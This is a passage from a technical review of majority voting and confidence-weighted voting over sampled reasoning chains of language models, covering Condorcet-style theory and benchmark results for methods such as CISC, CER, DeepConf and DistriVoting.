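In a self-consistency vote, all the votes come from one model. If the model, the prompt and the settings stay fixed, the chains for a question are independent draws from a single distribution, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. The independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes therefore holds exactly, whereas it holds only approximately for human jurors. It fails if the provider changes the model between samples, or if the model's earlier solutions are included in its context.

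His other assumption, that voters are right more often than not, is the one that can fail. All chains for a question have the same probability of being right, and on a hard question that probability can be 30%. As the number of chains grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model, so the majority vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong.

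Suppose 40% of chains give the right answer and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets 10%, so the vote converges on the right answer as more chains are sampled. If the same 60% all give one wrong answer, the vote converges on that answer instead. Single-sample accuracy is 40% in both cases, so whether voting helps also depends on how concentrated the errors are.

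Condorcet's conclusion requires votes that are both independent and competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between these two conditions in jury theorems, and it applies to sampled chains. Across a whole benchmark, a model may be right 70% of the time, but its chains are not independent, because one wrong chain is a sign that the question is hard and that the next chain will be wrong too. On a single question the chains are independent, but the model may be right less than half of the time, which accuracy measured over the whole benchmark hides.

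Two benchmarks of two-option questions can have the same single-sample accuracy of 70% but respond differently to voting. On the first, each chain has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and a large enough vote gets everything right. On the second, the chance is 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half. A vote over five chains is then right 70.3% of the time, hardly better than one chain. A very large vote is right only 50% of the time, worse than one chain, because it gets every question in the harder half wrong.

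The encyclopedia entry gives a version of the theorem that allows for hard questions. It assumes that voters' accuracy exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. The second benchmark violates this assumption. When the assumption holds, the majority becomes more accurate as voters are added, but only up to a limit. That limit is the share of questions on which voters are more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which their accuracy is exactly one half. If a model leans towards the wrong answer on 10% of questions, no number of chains will raise the vote's accuracy above 90%.

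### Why the plain majority is hard to beat

If all voters are equally accurate, the formula for the best weights gives them equal weight, and the weighted vote becomes a majority vote. Ai and colleagues derive this as a corollary and apply it to self-consistency, where every chain comes from the same model.

Their main proof assumes that votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed, and chains from one model fail that test because they also share the difficulty of the question. Ai and colleagues extend their results beyond this assumption in an appendix, and an older theorem by Shapley and Grofman does without it too. It requires only that the voters are interchangeable, so that nothing but the number of right votes matters. Let p(k) be the probability that exactly k of N voters are right. The majority vote is then the best rule if and only if

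$$p(k) \ge p(N-k) \quad \text{for all } k > N/2$$

With 14 chains, this means that an answer with 8 votes must be right at least as often as the answer with the other 6, and the same must hold for every larger majority, up to 14 against 0. Ordinary benchmarks probably meet this condition. A collection of trick questions like the car wash problem would not, and the best rule there would be to return the minority answer. Shapley and Grofman give an extreme example in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, so if all three agree, they must all be wrong.

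To improve on the majority vote for chains from one model, a system therefore needs a confidence signal that distinguishes correct from incorrect chains on the same question. In *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, Dietrich shows that the log-odds result also holds when voters report more than a vote, such as a degree of belief. The best weight is then the logarithm of the ratio of the report's probability if the answer is correct to its probability if the answer is incorrect.

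Abstaining is a simple form of weighting in which each voter's weight is 0 or 1. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends the jury theorem to voters who learn from feedback how reliable they are and abstain unless they are confident enough. This improves the electorate because some voters are more reliable than others. It would not help with chains if the feedback concerned the model as a whole, because every chain would have the same estimated reliability and they would all vote or all abstain.

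### When weights change the answer

How good does a signal have to be? Let s(a) be the share of chains that a model gives to answer a in the long run, and let μ(a) be the average weight of those chains. The total weight behind answer a, divided by the number of chains m, approaches the product of the two:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\, w_i \;\longrightarrow\; s(a)\,\mu(a)$$

With many chains, the weighted vote returns the answer for which this product is largest. The correct answer c beats a wrong answer b if

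$$\frac{\mu(c)}{\mu(b)} > \frac{s(b)}{s(c)}$$

If 40% of the chains give the correct answer and 60% give the same wrong answer, the correct chains need an average weight more than 1.5 times that of the wrong ones to win the weighted vote. The required ratio rises steeply as the correct answer becomes rarer.

| Share of chains with the correct answer | Share with one wrong answer | Ratio of average weights to exceed |
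|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 |

The same condition shows how weighting can do harm. Suppose 60% of the chains give the correct answer and the other 40% share a wrong one. If the wrong chains have more than 1.5 times the average weight of the correct ones, a weighted vote over many chains returns the wrong answer, while a majority vote would return the right one. When the signal carries no information, the two averages are equal and the weighted vote returns the most likely answer, as a majority vote does.

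The rescaling that Taubenfeld and colleagues use limits how much more weight one chain can have than another. If the raw confidences lie between 0 and 1 and the temperature T is 1, the maximum ratio is e ≈ 2.72. When all the wrong chains give the same answer, a correct answer with less than 27% of the chains therefore cannot win a large vote, even if the confidence signal is perfect. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the maximum ratio to 7.4 and reduces the minimum share to 12%, but it also gives a confidently wrong chain more weight.

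### How many chains, and how much to trust a split

Weights can also help when the correct answer is already the most likely one, by reaching it with fewer chains. In the two-answer case with p = 0.6, the correct answer leads by an average of 0.2 votes per chain, but random variation in the votes is large by comparison. For a large sample, the number of chains needed for 90% accuracy is roughly

$$m \approx 1.28^2 \times \frac{\text{variance per chain}}{(\text{average lead per chain})^2} = 1.64 \times \frac{0.96}{0.04} \approx 39$$

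The exact calculation gives 41.

If every correct chain has a weight of 2 and every wrong one a weight of 1, the average lead per chain rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the correct answer wins whenever it has more than a third of the chains. With five chains, the weighted vote is right 91% of the time.

This example overstates the benefit of weighting, because a signal that always gives 2 to correct chains and 1 to wrong ones would reveal the answer from a single chain. With real signals, the weights of correct and wrong chains overlap. Suppose half of the correct chains have a weight of 4 and the rest 0, while half of the wrong chains have a weight of 2 and the rest 0. The averages are still 2 and 1, but the vote now needs about 13 chains. Noise in the signal affects how many chains the vote needs, but with enough chains, the average weights determine which answer wins.

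A split vote is harder to read than it looks. Sasahara and colleagues take 14 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The majority is right 93.8% of the time before anyone has seen the votes. If the votes turn out to be 8 to 6, that falls to 84.5%. The calculation compares the chance that 8 are right with the chance that 6 are:

$$P(\text{majority right} \mid 8\text{–}6) = \frac{0.7^8 \times 0.3^6}{0.7^8 \times 0.3^6 + 0.7^6 \times 0.3^8} = \frac{1}{1+(0.3/0.7)^2} \approx 0.845$$

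The final expression depends only on the two-vote margin, so when the accuracy is known, an 8–6 split is exactly as convincing as a 2–0 split.

If each voter is right only 30% of the time, the same 8–6 split means that the majority is right with probability 0.155. We can't tell from the votes which case applies, because an 8–6 split is equally likely in both, at about 15%. Sasahara and colleagues make the general point that the distribution of splits is the same for an accuracy of p as for 1 − p.

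In practice, a model is more accurate on some questions than on others. Suppose it is right 70% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 30% of the time on the tenth. An 8–6 majority is right 77.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.845 + 0.1 × 0.155). A unanimous vote of 14 is right almost exactly 90% of the time, because practically every unanimous vote on the second kind of question is wrong. Sampling more chains won't raise that figure. Raising it requires information other than the votes that separates the two kinds of question.

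### Estimation error and model error

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate what more sampling can fix from what it can't. They treat the share of votes for an answer as an estimate of confidence and measure its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a majority vote over n chains, where the model gives the answer with probability p, the expected error is

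$$\underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(p - \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}])^2}_{\text{model error}}$$

The estimation error comes from sampling too few chains. For an answer with p = 0.6, it is 0.048 with five chains and 0.006 with forty. The model error does not depend on the number of chains. For the same answer, it is 0.16 if the answer is correct and 0.36 if it is wrong. When the chains share an error, the model error is large, and sampling more chains makes the estimate of p more precise without reducing the model error.

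Committing to an answer too early can cause estimation error, when a system stops after too few chains, or model error, when most chains settle on the same wrong answer.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues wanted the estimation error to shrink faster than 1/n, so they used the probability that the model assigned to each chain. Majority voting needs many chains to estimate how common an answer is, but a chain's probability is known exactly after one sample. Their estimate for an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sampled chains that reach it. In their analysis, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to αⁿ, where α = 1 − p/k and k is the number of distinct chains that lead to the answer.

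How fast αⁿ shrinks depends on k. With p = 0.6, forty chains reduce αⁿ to 0.08 if k = 10, but only to 0.998 if k = 10,000. A solution of several hundred words has far more than 10,000 possible wordings, so the exponential speed-up would mostly disappear for long chains. Zhou, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the rate worsens when probabilities are very small. Raw probabilities also still favour short chains, so the shortest chain alone can decide the vote.

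To deal with the small probabilities, they discard unlikely chains before the vote. For each question, they fit two overlapping distributions to the chains' probabilities, one for likely chains and one for unlikely chains, and drop those that more probably belong to the unlikely group. In case the fit is poor, they keep every chain whose probability is above the average. The full method, RPC (Reasoning-pruning Perplexity Consistency), combines this pruning with the summed probabilities. They prove that pruning works well with high probability, but the proof assumes a cut-off equal to the model's probability of giving the correct answer, which is unknown in practice.

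The tests of RPC used four sets of mathematics problems and InternLM2-Math-Plus, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The number of chains is the smallest that matched or beat the majority vote's best result.

| Test | Majority vote accuracy | RPC accuracy | Chains, majority vote | Chains, RPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.57% | 51.95% | 64 | 32 |
| MathOdyssey | 28.25% | 31.62% | 112 | 32 |
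| OlympiadBench | 11.07% | 11.14% | 128 | 64 |
| AIME (1983–2024) | 9.40% | 9.74% | 128 | 48 |

RPC needed at most half as many chains on every test. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.29 points, with most of the gain from MathOdyssey, and average calibration error fell from 13.4% to 12.4%. Picking the most probable chain without a vote gave an average accuracy of 21.9%, compared with 24.8% for the majority vote.

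Much of the benefit seems to come from pruning. Without it, summing probabilities saved no chains on MathOdyssey or OlympiadBench. Zhou, Tan and colleagues list a 50% saving on AIME, but accuracy there was 9.00%, below the majority vote's 9.40%. The gains also depend on the model. With DeepSeekMath-RL, another 7-billion-parameter model, RPC improved on the majority vote by 0.01 to 0.57 points.

Pruning also has a risk that isn't visible in these averages. When the model leans towards a wrong answer, the correct chains may well be the unlikely ones, and discarding them would make the vote reach the wrong answer sooner. Such cases could be common on AIME, where every method in the comparison got more than 90% of the problems wrong.

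## Weights taken from the model's own confidence

RPC weights each chain by the probability the model assigned to its whole text, the oldest confidence signal in voting. Later methods have the model rate each chain, or use its token probabilities only at the points that seem to matter. All of these methods have reported gains over a majority vote, but the weights account for only part of those gains.

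### The probability of the whole chain

Wang and colleagues tested this signal in the paper that introduced the majority vote. They sampled 40 chains per question from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and combined them in several ways. These are the results on GSM8K.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chain, greedy decoding | 56.5% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% |
| Weighted vote, probability normalised for length | 74.1% |
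| Weighted vote, raw probability | 59.9% |
| Highest average weight, probability normalised for length | 22.1% |

The majority vote beat a single greedy chain by 17.9 percentage points, but used 40 times as many chains. Length-normalised weights made almost no difference here or on other tests. They scored 86.8% on SVAMP, another set of math word problems, against 86.6% for the majority vote, and tied with it on two more tests. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave all its chains for a question about the same probability, so weighting the votes gave nearly the same result as counting them equally.

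Raw probabilities favour short chains and can instead let one chain outweigh the other 39, and accuracy drops back towards that of a single chain. Averaging the weights behind each answer, instead of adding them up, lets an answer that appeared once compete on equal terms with one that appeared 30 times. Accuracy then falls to 22.1% (last row of the table), so nearly all the useful information was in the counts.

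All the votes used the same 40 chains per question, and the weights had no settings to tune on labelled data.

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*. They replaced random sampling with a search that produces distinct chains, each with a known probability, and tested three versions of it on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Weighting the final answers by those probabilities scored 1.1 to 3.3 points lower than equal weights in four of the six comparisons, and at most 0.3 points higher in the other two. Their method uses equal weights by default.

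### Asking the model to rate its own chain

Taubenfeld and colleagues suspected that scores which look alike might still rank the chains usefully if the vote magnified the differences. Their method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), has four steps:

1. The model writes m chains, as it would for a majority vote.
2. The system appends a line to each chain announcing a rating of the answer as either 0 or 1, and stops just before the number. The probability that the model gives to "1" as the next token is the chain's confidence. This signal is known as P(True).
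3. The rescaling formula, a softmax with temperature T, turns the confidences into weights.
4. The answer with the largest total weight wins.

The second step takes little compute because the added line has about 20 tokens, the model generates only one more token, and the system can reuse its computation for the chain. But the step requires access to token probabilities.

T determines how much small differences in confidence affect the weights. If two chains have P(True) values of 0.97 and 0.94, the first has 1.03 times the weight of the second at T = 1, so the result is effectively a majority vote. At T = 0.02, it has 4.5 times the weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested the limit as T approaches zero, where the most confident chain alone determines the answer. With ten chains, this method's accuracy was 4.5% below that of the majority vote.

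They tuned T separately for each model and confidence signal, using the correct answers to 10% of the questions, pooled across the benchmarks. The choice of T matters most for signals with a wide numerical range. If the model rates its confidence from 0 to 100 and T = 1, a chain rated 95 has 148 times the weight of a chain rated 90. Accuracy with this setting was 1.4% below the majority vote with 10 chains and 2.6% below it with 30.

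The test covered nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The four benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks), had about 17,000 questions in total. Each model generated 30 chains per question. To estimate the accuracy of a vote over ten chains, for example, the researchers drew 500 random sets of ten from the 30 and averaged the results. CISC and the majority vote used the same chains, so CISC needed extra computation only for the added line.

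They compared P(True) with three other signals. The results below are for ten chains. The third column shows how many fewer chains CISC needed than a majority vote to reach the same accuracy.

| Signal | Accuracy gain | Chains saved |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating, 0 or 1 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Model's rating, 0 to 100 | 0.4% | 30% |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.8% | 31% |
| P(True) | 1.1% | 46% |

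A majority vote needed 18.6 chains on average to match ten chains weighted by P(True), so weighting used 46% fewer chains (1 − 10/18.6). When even 30 chains were too few for the majority vote to catch up, the researchers counted 31, so the true reduction could be larger.

The accuracy gain is much smaller, and it is relative, so a majority vote that scores 70.0% would rise to about 70.8%. A small gain can correspond to a large saving because a majority vote improves very slowly after the first few chains, so it needs many extra chains to match even a small advantage. On GSM8K, an accuracy gain of only 0.6% corresponded to a saving of 53%, while on MATH a gain of 2.0% corresponded to a saving of only 34%. The saving therefore reflects the flatness of the majority vote's accuracy curve as much as the quality of the weights.

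Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used the confidences only when the majority vote was tied, they saved 28% of the chains and raised accuracy by 0.7%, compared with 46% and 1.1% for the full method. With five chains, where ties matter more, tie-breaking alone raised accuracy by 1.3%, compared with 1.6% for the full method. A system could therefore get most of the benefit by keeping the majority vote and using the confidences only to break ties. This would also prevent a confidently wrong minority from overturning a clear majority.

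### Why the best-calibrated signal helped least

The rating of 0 or 1 helped CISC least of all the signals but was the best calibrated. The next table compares the signals' calibration error with their within-question discrimination, for which chance is 50%.

| Signal | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Model's rating, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
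| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% |

Ranking the signals by discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by chains saved. Calibration doesn't predict chains saved in this way, because a well-calibrated signal can give every chain for a question the same weight, as in the thought experiment with easy and hard questions. A rating of 0 or 1 comes close to this when the model gives nearly every chain a 1. Taubenfeld and colleagues rescaled each signal to fit the data before measuring calibration, and an almost constant signal can look well calibrated after rescaling if it matches the model's average accuracy.

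Even P(True) ranks the wrong chain higher in nearly four pairs out of ten. It did best with the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K, at 81.4%, and worst with the largest Qwen model on Big-Bench Hard, at 53.5%. Larger models were not clearly better. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 63.2% and the 123-billion-parameter one scored 61.7%.

To see what the signal responds to, two doctoral students looked for signs of poor reasoning in 90 chains for MMLU-Pro questions, without knowing the confidences or the correct answers. They found them in 67% of the chains with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Low-confidence chains were more likely to reach a result that matched none of the options (38%, against 13% for high confidence) or to leave a calculation unfinished (22% against 2%). They were not more likely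 to waver between several plausible answers (11% against 16%).

A careful reader can spot these slips in a single chain. A shared error may not be detectable this way, because a chain can reason fluently from a wrong assumption that most of the other chains also make. P(True) would then be a poor signal of the error, and might even be higher for the wrong chains.

### Confidence stated as a word or a number

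When a provider hides token probabilities, a system can still ask the model to state its confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested this with gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. They drew 16 answers per question on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy to 75.3% with three verbal levels (weighted 3, 2 and 1) and to 78.3% with a score from 0 to 10 used directly as the weight.

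The gain of 5.2 points is several times what Taubenfeld and colleagues found for ratings from 0 to 100, but some of it could come from a change of prompt. The majority vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the three votes combined different sets of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the confidence question left accuracy unchanged in the open models they tested, which makes this explanation less likely. All three methods used 16 answers, and the weights were fixed rather than tuned on labelled questions. The researchers call the experiment an illustration and recommend checking stated confidence on labelled examples before relying on it.

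The rest of their study supports that caution. They compared the stated confidence of 30 open models with the probability that each model gave its chosen answer. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions tended to give high scores to nearly everything, so the scores do little to separate answers in a vote. This may be why the finer scale did better than three levels. Stated confidence also rose when the prompt began with criticism, praise or an irrelevant sentence, but none of these made it match the model's probabilities better.

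### Confidence at the intermediate results

A whole-chain probability gives every word equal importance, including the phrasing around the calculation. A model can split its probability between "so" and "therefore" while putting nearly all of it on one result for the arithmetic. *CER* (Confidence Enhanced Reasoning; Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) therefore measures confidence from only the tokens that make up intermediate and final results. In math problems these are the numbers at the end of each step, and in factual questions they are proper nouns.

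The confidence of one result is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The confidence of a chain with n results, c₁ to cₙ, is a weighted average in which later results matter more:

$$c_{\text{chain}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j}$$

If a chain has three results with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its weight in the vote is (0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8)/6, or about 0.72.

Razghandi and colleagues tested CER on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each test had 500 questions, and every method except greedy decoding used ten chains per question. On three sets of math problems, CER beat the majority vote for every model, by 0.4 to 7.4 points and 3.8 on average. The smallest gain amounts to two questions out of 500. These gains are larger than CISC's, but the models are weaker and the samples smaller.

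Majority voting was a weak baseline on factual questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Mistral 7B scored 37.0% with majority voting, 44.8% with a single greedy chain and 54.4% with CER. In five of the eight combinations of model and factual test, one greedy chain beat a majority vote over ten. One likely reason is that Razghandi and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if their text matched exactly, so different ways of writing one name would split the vote. Sampling at a temperature of 1 may also have hurt the vote, since it produces more unlikely answers than a lower temperature would.

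CER has no parameter that needs labelled data, though its designers compared several formulas on the benchmarks. Taking the lowest confidence in the chain or multiplying the confidences worked about as well as the weighted average. Using only the final answer's confidence did clearly worse, so confidence in the intermediate results adds information. This fits Scalena and colleagues' finding that a model's confidence is already high by the time it reaches its final answer.

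CER's gain over the majority vote was small on the one reasoning model tested, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. CER scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 89.8% for the majority vote, and 24.4% on TriviaQA, against 22.4%.

P(True), another of their baselines, did worse than the majority vote on the math tests for three of the four models. For Mistral 7B, it averaged 24.2%, compared with 34.4% for the majority vote. This conflicts with the results of Taubenfeld and colleagues, who found gains with nearly every model. The two teams may have turned the scores into votes differently, and it is easy to get poor results from a signal that works only with a well-chosen temperature.

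### The least confident stretch of a long chain

Reasoning models write chains of many thousands of tokens, and an average over all of them can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, designed their method, DeepConf, around such passages. It starts from the confidence of a single token position i, calculated from the k most probable tokens there:

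$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Counterintuitively, a high value means that the model is sure. When one token has nearly all the probability, the alternatives have tiny probabilities, whose very negative logarithms make the negated average large. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.001 give a confidence of 3.8, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.2.

Fu and colleagues then average these values over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and score each chain in one of several ways. The lowest-window score is the confidence of the window with the lowest average. Another score averages the lowest 10% of windows. Tail confidence uses only the last 2,048 tokens.

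A filter first keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of the chains for the question. The remaining chains then vote, each weighted by its confidence.

The five open reasoning models tested were two sizes of Qwen3, two sizes of gpt-oss, and DeepSeek-8B, a Qwen3 model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA Diamond, and two university-run math competitions, HMMT and BRUMO. For each question the researchers generated 4,096 chains, drew 512 of them for a vote, and repeated the draw 64 times.

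The majority vote averaged 83.0% over the 23 combinations of model and benchmark. These are the averages for weighted votes with and without the 10% filter.

| Part of the chain used for confidence | All 512 chains | Top 10% of chains |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Lowest window | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| First 10% of the chain | 83.0% | 81.9% |

The filter accounts for nearly all of the gain. Without it, the weights add at most 0.2 points, probably because the confidences of right and wrong chains are too similar for the weights to reverse many majorities, as they were for Wang and colleagues. The filter is itself an extreme form of weighting, which gives nine chains out of ten a weight of zero and leaves about 51 to vote. Confidence in the opening of a chain does not indicate whether the chain is right, and filtering by it lowers accuracy.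 Fu and colleagues explain that early tokens mostly restate the problem and explore plans.

An average gain of 1.5 points conceals large differences between settings. The next table uses tail confidence throughout.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Weighted vote, all chains | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
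| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 72.2% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 75.7% |

The paper's headline result is 99.9% on AIME 2025. That test has only 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 points. The gain over the majority vote is slightly less than one problem, and the 6.9-point drop for Qwen3-8B is about two. Repeating the draw 64 times measures how much the result depends on which chains were sampled, but not how the method would do on 30 different problems. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the gains from the same filter were between 0.3 and 1.9 points.

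Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the most confident chains share a wrong answer. Suppose 70 of 100 chains give the right answer and 30 give the same wrong one, but seven of the ten most confident chains are wrong. A majority vote over all 100 chains returns the right answer, but a vote over only those ten returns the wrong one. In the worst case they report, keeping only the top 10% of chains by whole-chain score cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on HMMT from 92.9% to 80.3%.

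Keeping 90% of the chains is much safer than keeping 10%. With the lowest-window score, keeping 90% changed the best accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.7 points across 20 combinations of model and math benchmark, with an average gain of 0.2. Keeping 10% gave an average gain of 1.2 points but lowered accuracy in eight of the 20. The researchers trained nothing and fit no parameters to held-out labels, but they compared filters, window sizes and scores on the same benchmarks they report. Someone with a new model would need labelled questions to choose a filter. In the table above, the same filter helps gpt-oss-120b on one competition and hurts it on another.

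Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops sharply where a chain repeats phrases such as "wait" and "think again". Penalising such passages could favour chains in which the model picks an answer early and never rechecks it. This is harmless when the early answer is right, but when it is wrong, the filter would remove the chains in which the model reconsiders it.

The second form of DeepConf saves computation by stopping low-confidence chains while the model is still writing them. The system first completes 16 chains and uses their lowest-window scores to set a threshold. The strict version, DeepConf-low, sets it so that only the best 10% of those chains would pass. The system then stops any new chain as soon as the score of its current window falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or after 512 chains.

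With gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, this method scored 97.9% and used 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 chains, which scored 97.1%. With Qwen3-8B on the same test, it used 52.7% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 82.5% to 78.1%.

Only part of the saving comes from the confidence scores. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, abandoning weak chains cut the tokens by 30%, and ending the sampling once the answers agreed raised the cut to 67%. A majority vote could also stop when its answers agree, but Fu and colleagues compare DeepConf with a majority vote that always completes 512 chains. Both use the same amount of compute in the first form of the method, where every vote draws on 512 finished chains, but in the second form the baseline uses more than it needs to. Fu and colleagues chose the 95% level after comparing several values on AIME 2024, which is also one of the tests.

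Li and colleagues tested the first form of DeepConf at a much smaller scale, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, eight chains and windows of 64 tokens. The best variant scored 33.4% on GSM8K, against 31.6% for a majority vote. Keeping only the top 10% by whole-chain confidence, or about one of the eight chains, scored 26.2%. A filter this strict needs hundreds of chains, so it is of little use with only eight. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised the plain majority vote to 41.3%, a much larger improvement than any of the confidence scores produced.

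### Letting the scores set the cut-off

A fixed cut-off of 10% does not adjust to how many chains are likely to be right on a given question. *Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with DistriVoting, a method that adapts the cut-off to each question. DistriVoting fits two overlapping bell curves to the confidences of a question's chains and keeps the chains that belong to the higher-confidence curve. RPC prunes in a similar way, but it uses the probabilities of whole chains, whereas DistriVoting uses DeepConf's token confidence, usually from the last step.

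Some wrong chains will still be in the higher group. To remove them, the method takes a vote among the lower group, giving extra weight to the least confident chains. If the winning answer differs from the higher group's own winner, the method removes the chains in the higher group that gave it. The method then fits the curves again and holds a final vote, first within bands of similar confidence and then between the bands.

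Each vote in the comparison used 128 chains per question, on the same five benchmarks that Fu and colleagues used. The averages count every question equally, so they mostly reflect results on GPQA Diamond, which has the most questions.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| Weighted vote, all chains | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Weighted vote, top 50% of chains | 74.8% | 75.2% |
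| Weighted vote, higher group only | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Full DistriVoting | 77.0% | 76.0% |

The weights alone again add only 0.2 points. Choosing the cut-off separately for each question adds more, and the remaining steps add 0.2 to 0.3 points. The gains are uneven here too. On HMMT, DeepSeek-R1-8B rose from 69.1% to 82.6%, while Qwen3-32B rose from 62.1% to 64.4%.

Fitting the curves requires no labelled answers, although the method has other settings, such as the number of confidence bands. An optional addition, SelfStepConf, inserts a prompt to reflect whenever the confidence of a reasoning step drops sharply. It raised the averages by a further 0.9 and 0.5 points, but this part of the gain does not come from better voting over the same chains, because SelfStepConf changes the chains and adds text to them.

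DistriVoting treats the more confident group of chains as correct on every question, even if all 128 chains are wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the accuracy of a weighted vote rises with the average confidence of correct chains minus that of wrong ones. When the wrong chains are more confident on average, this difference is negative, and widening the gap between the two averages lowers the bound.

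## Weights from regenerated chains, trained confidence and outside scorers

Weights can also come from rewriting part of a chain to see whether the answer changes, from retraining the model to make its confidence more informative, or from a second model that scores the chain.

### Rewriting the last quarter of a chain

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found that right answers reappear more often than wrong ones when a model rewrites the end of its chain. Their method turns this into a weight:

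1. The model writes a chain and gives an answer.
2. The system keeps the first 75% of the chain's tokens and discards the rest.
3. The model continues from the cut and gives a second answer.
4. If the two answers match, that answer gets a weight of 1. If they differ, each gets a smaller weight: 1/2 in the linear version, 1/4 in the quadratic and 1/8 in the cubic.
5. The system adds up the weights over all chains, and the answer with the largest total wins.

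Suppose three chains answer 15, 15 and 12, and their rewritten endings give 9, 12 and 12, respectively. A majority vote over the original chains returns 15. The cubic version returns 12, which gets 1 from the third chain and 1/8 from the second, while 15 gets 1/8 from each of the first two chains. The linear version is the same as a majority vote over all six answers, original and rewritten.

After the cut, the model continues reasoning and can still change its answer, whereas the truncation probe that Gai and colleagues used makes it answer immediately. The method requires the full text of the chain and a way to restart the model partway through it, but no token probabilities. It can't be used with the many commercial models that hide their reasoning or only summarise it.

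### The theorem, and a problem with it

Let π be the share of chains that give the right answer, r_C the probability that a right answer reappears after the rewrite, and r_W the same probability for a wrong answer. If a question has only two possible answers, then with enough chains the method returns the right one exactly when

$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

A chain whose two answers differ gives the same weight to both, so only chains with matching answers affect which answer wins. The right answer wins if π × r_C is larger than (1 − π) × r_W, which is the earlier share-times-weight condition with reproduction rates as the weights.

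On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. The threshold for the share of sampled answers that must be right is therefore 22.3/(66.0 + 22.3), or about 25%, whereas a majority vote needs more than 50%.

The 25% figure is implausible even if each question had only two possible answers, and these questions have many. With two, if a wrong chain keeps its answer only 22.3% of the time, it must switch to the right one 77.7% of the time. With a quarter of the original chains right, about 75% of the rewritten ones would be right (0.25 × 0.66 + 0.75 × 0.777), triple the original accuracy. But Iwase and colleagues found that rewritten answers were right about as often as the originals, with gaps of a few percentage points in most of their comparisons.

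Suppose that rewriting leaves accuracy unchanged. Then, with two answers, as many chains must switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right:

$$\pi(1-r_C) = (1-\pi)(1-r_W) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi r_C - (1-\pi) r_W = 2\pi - 1$$

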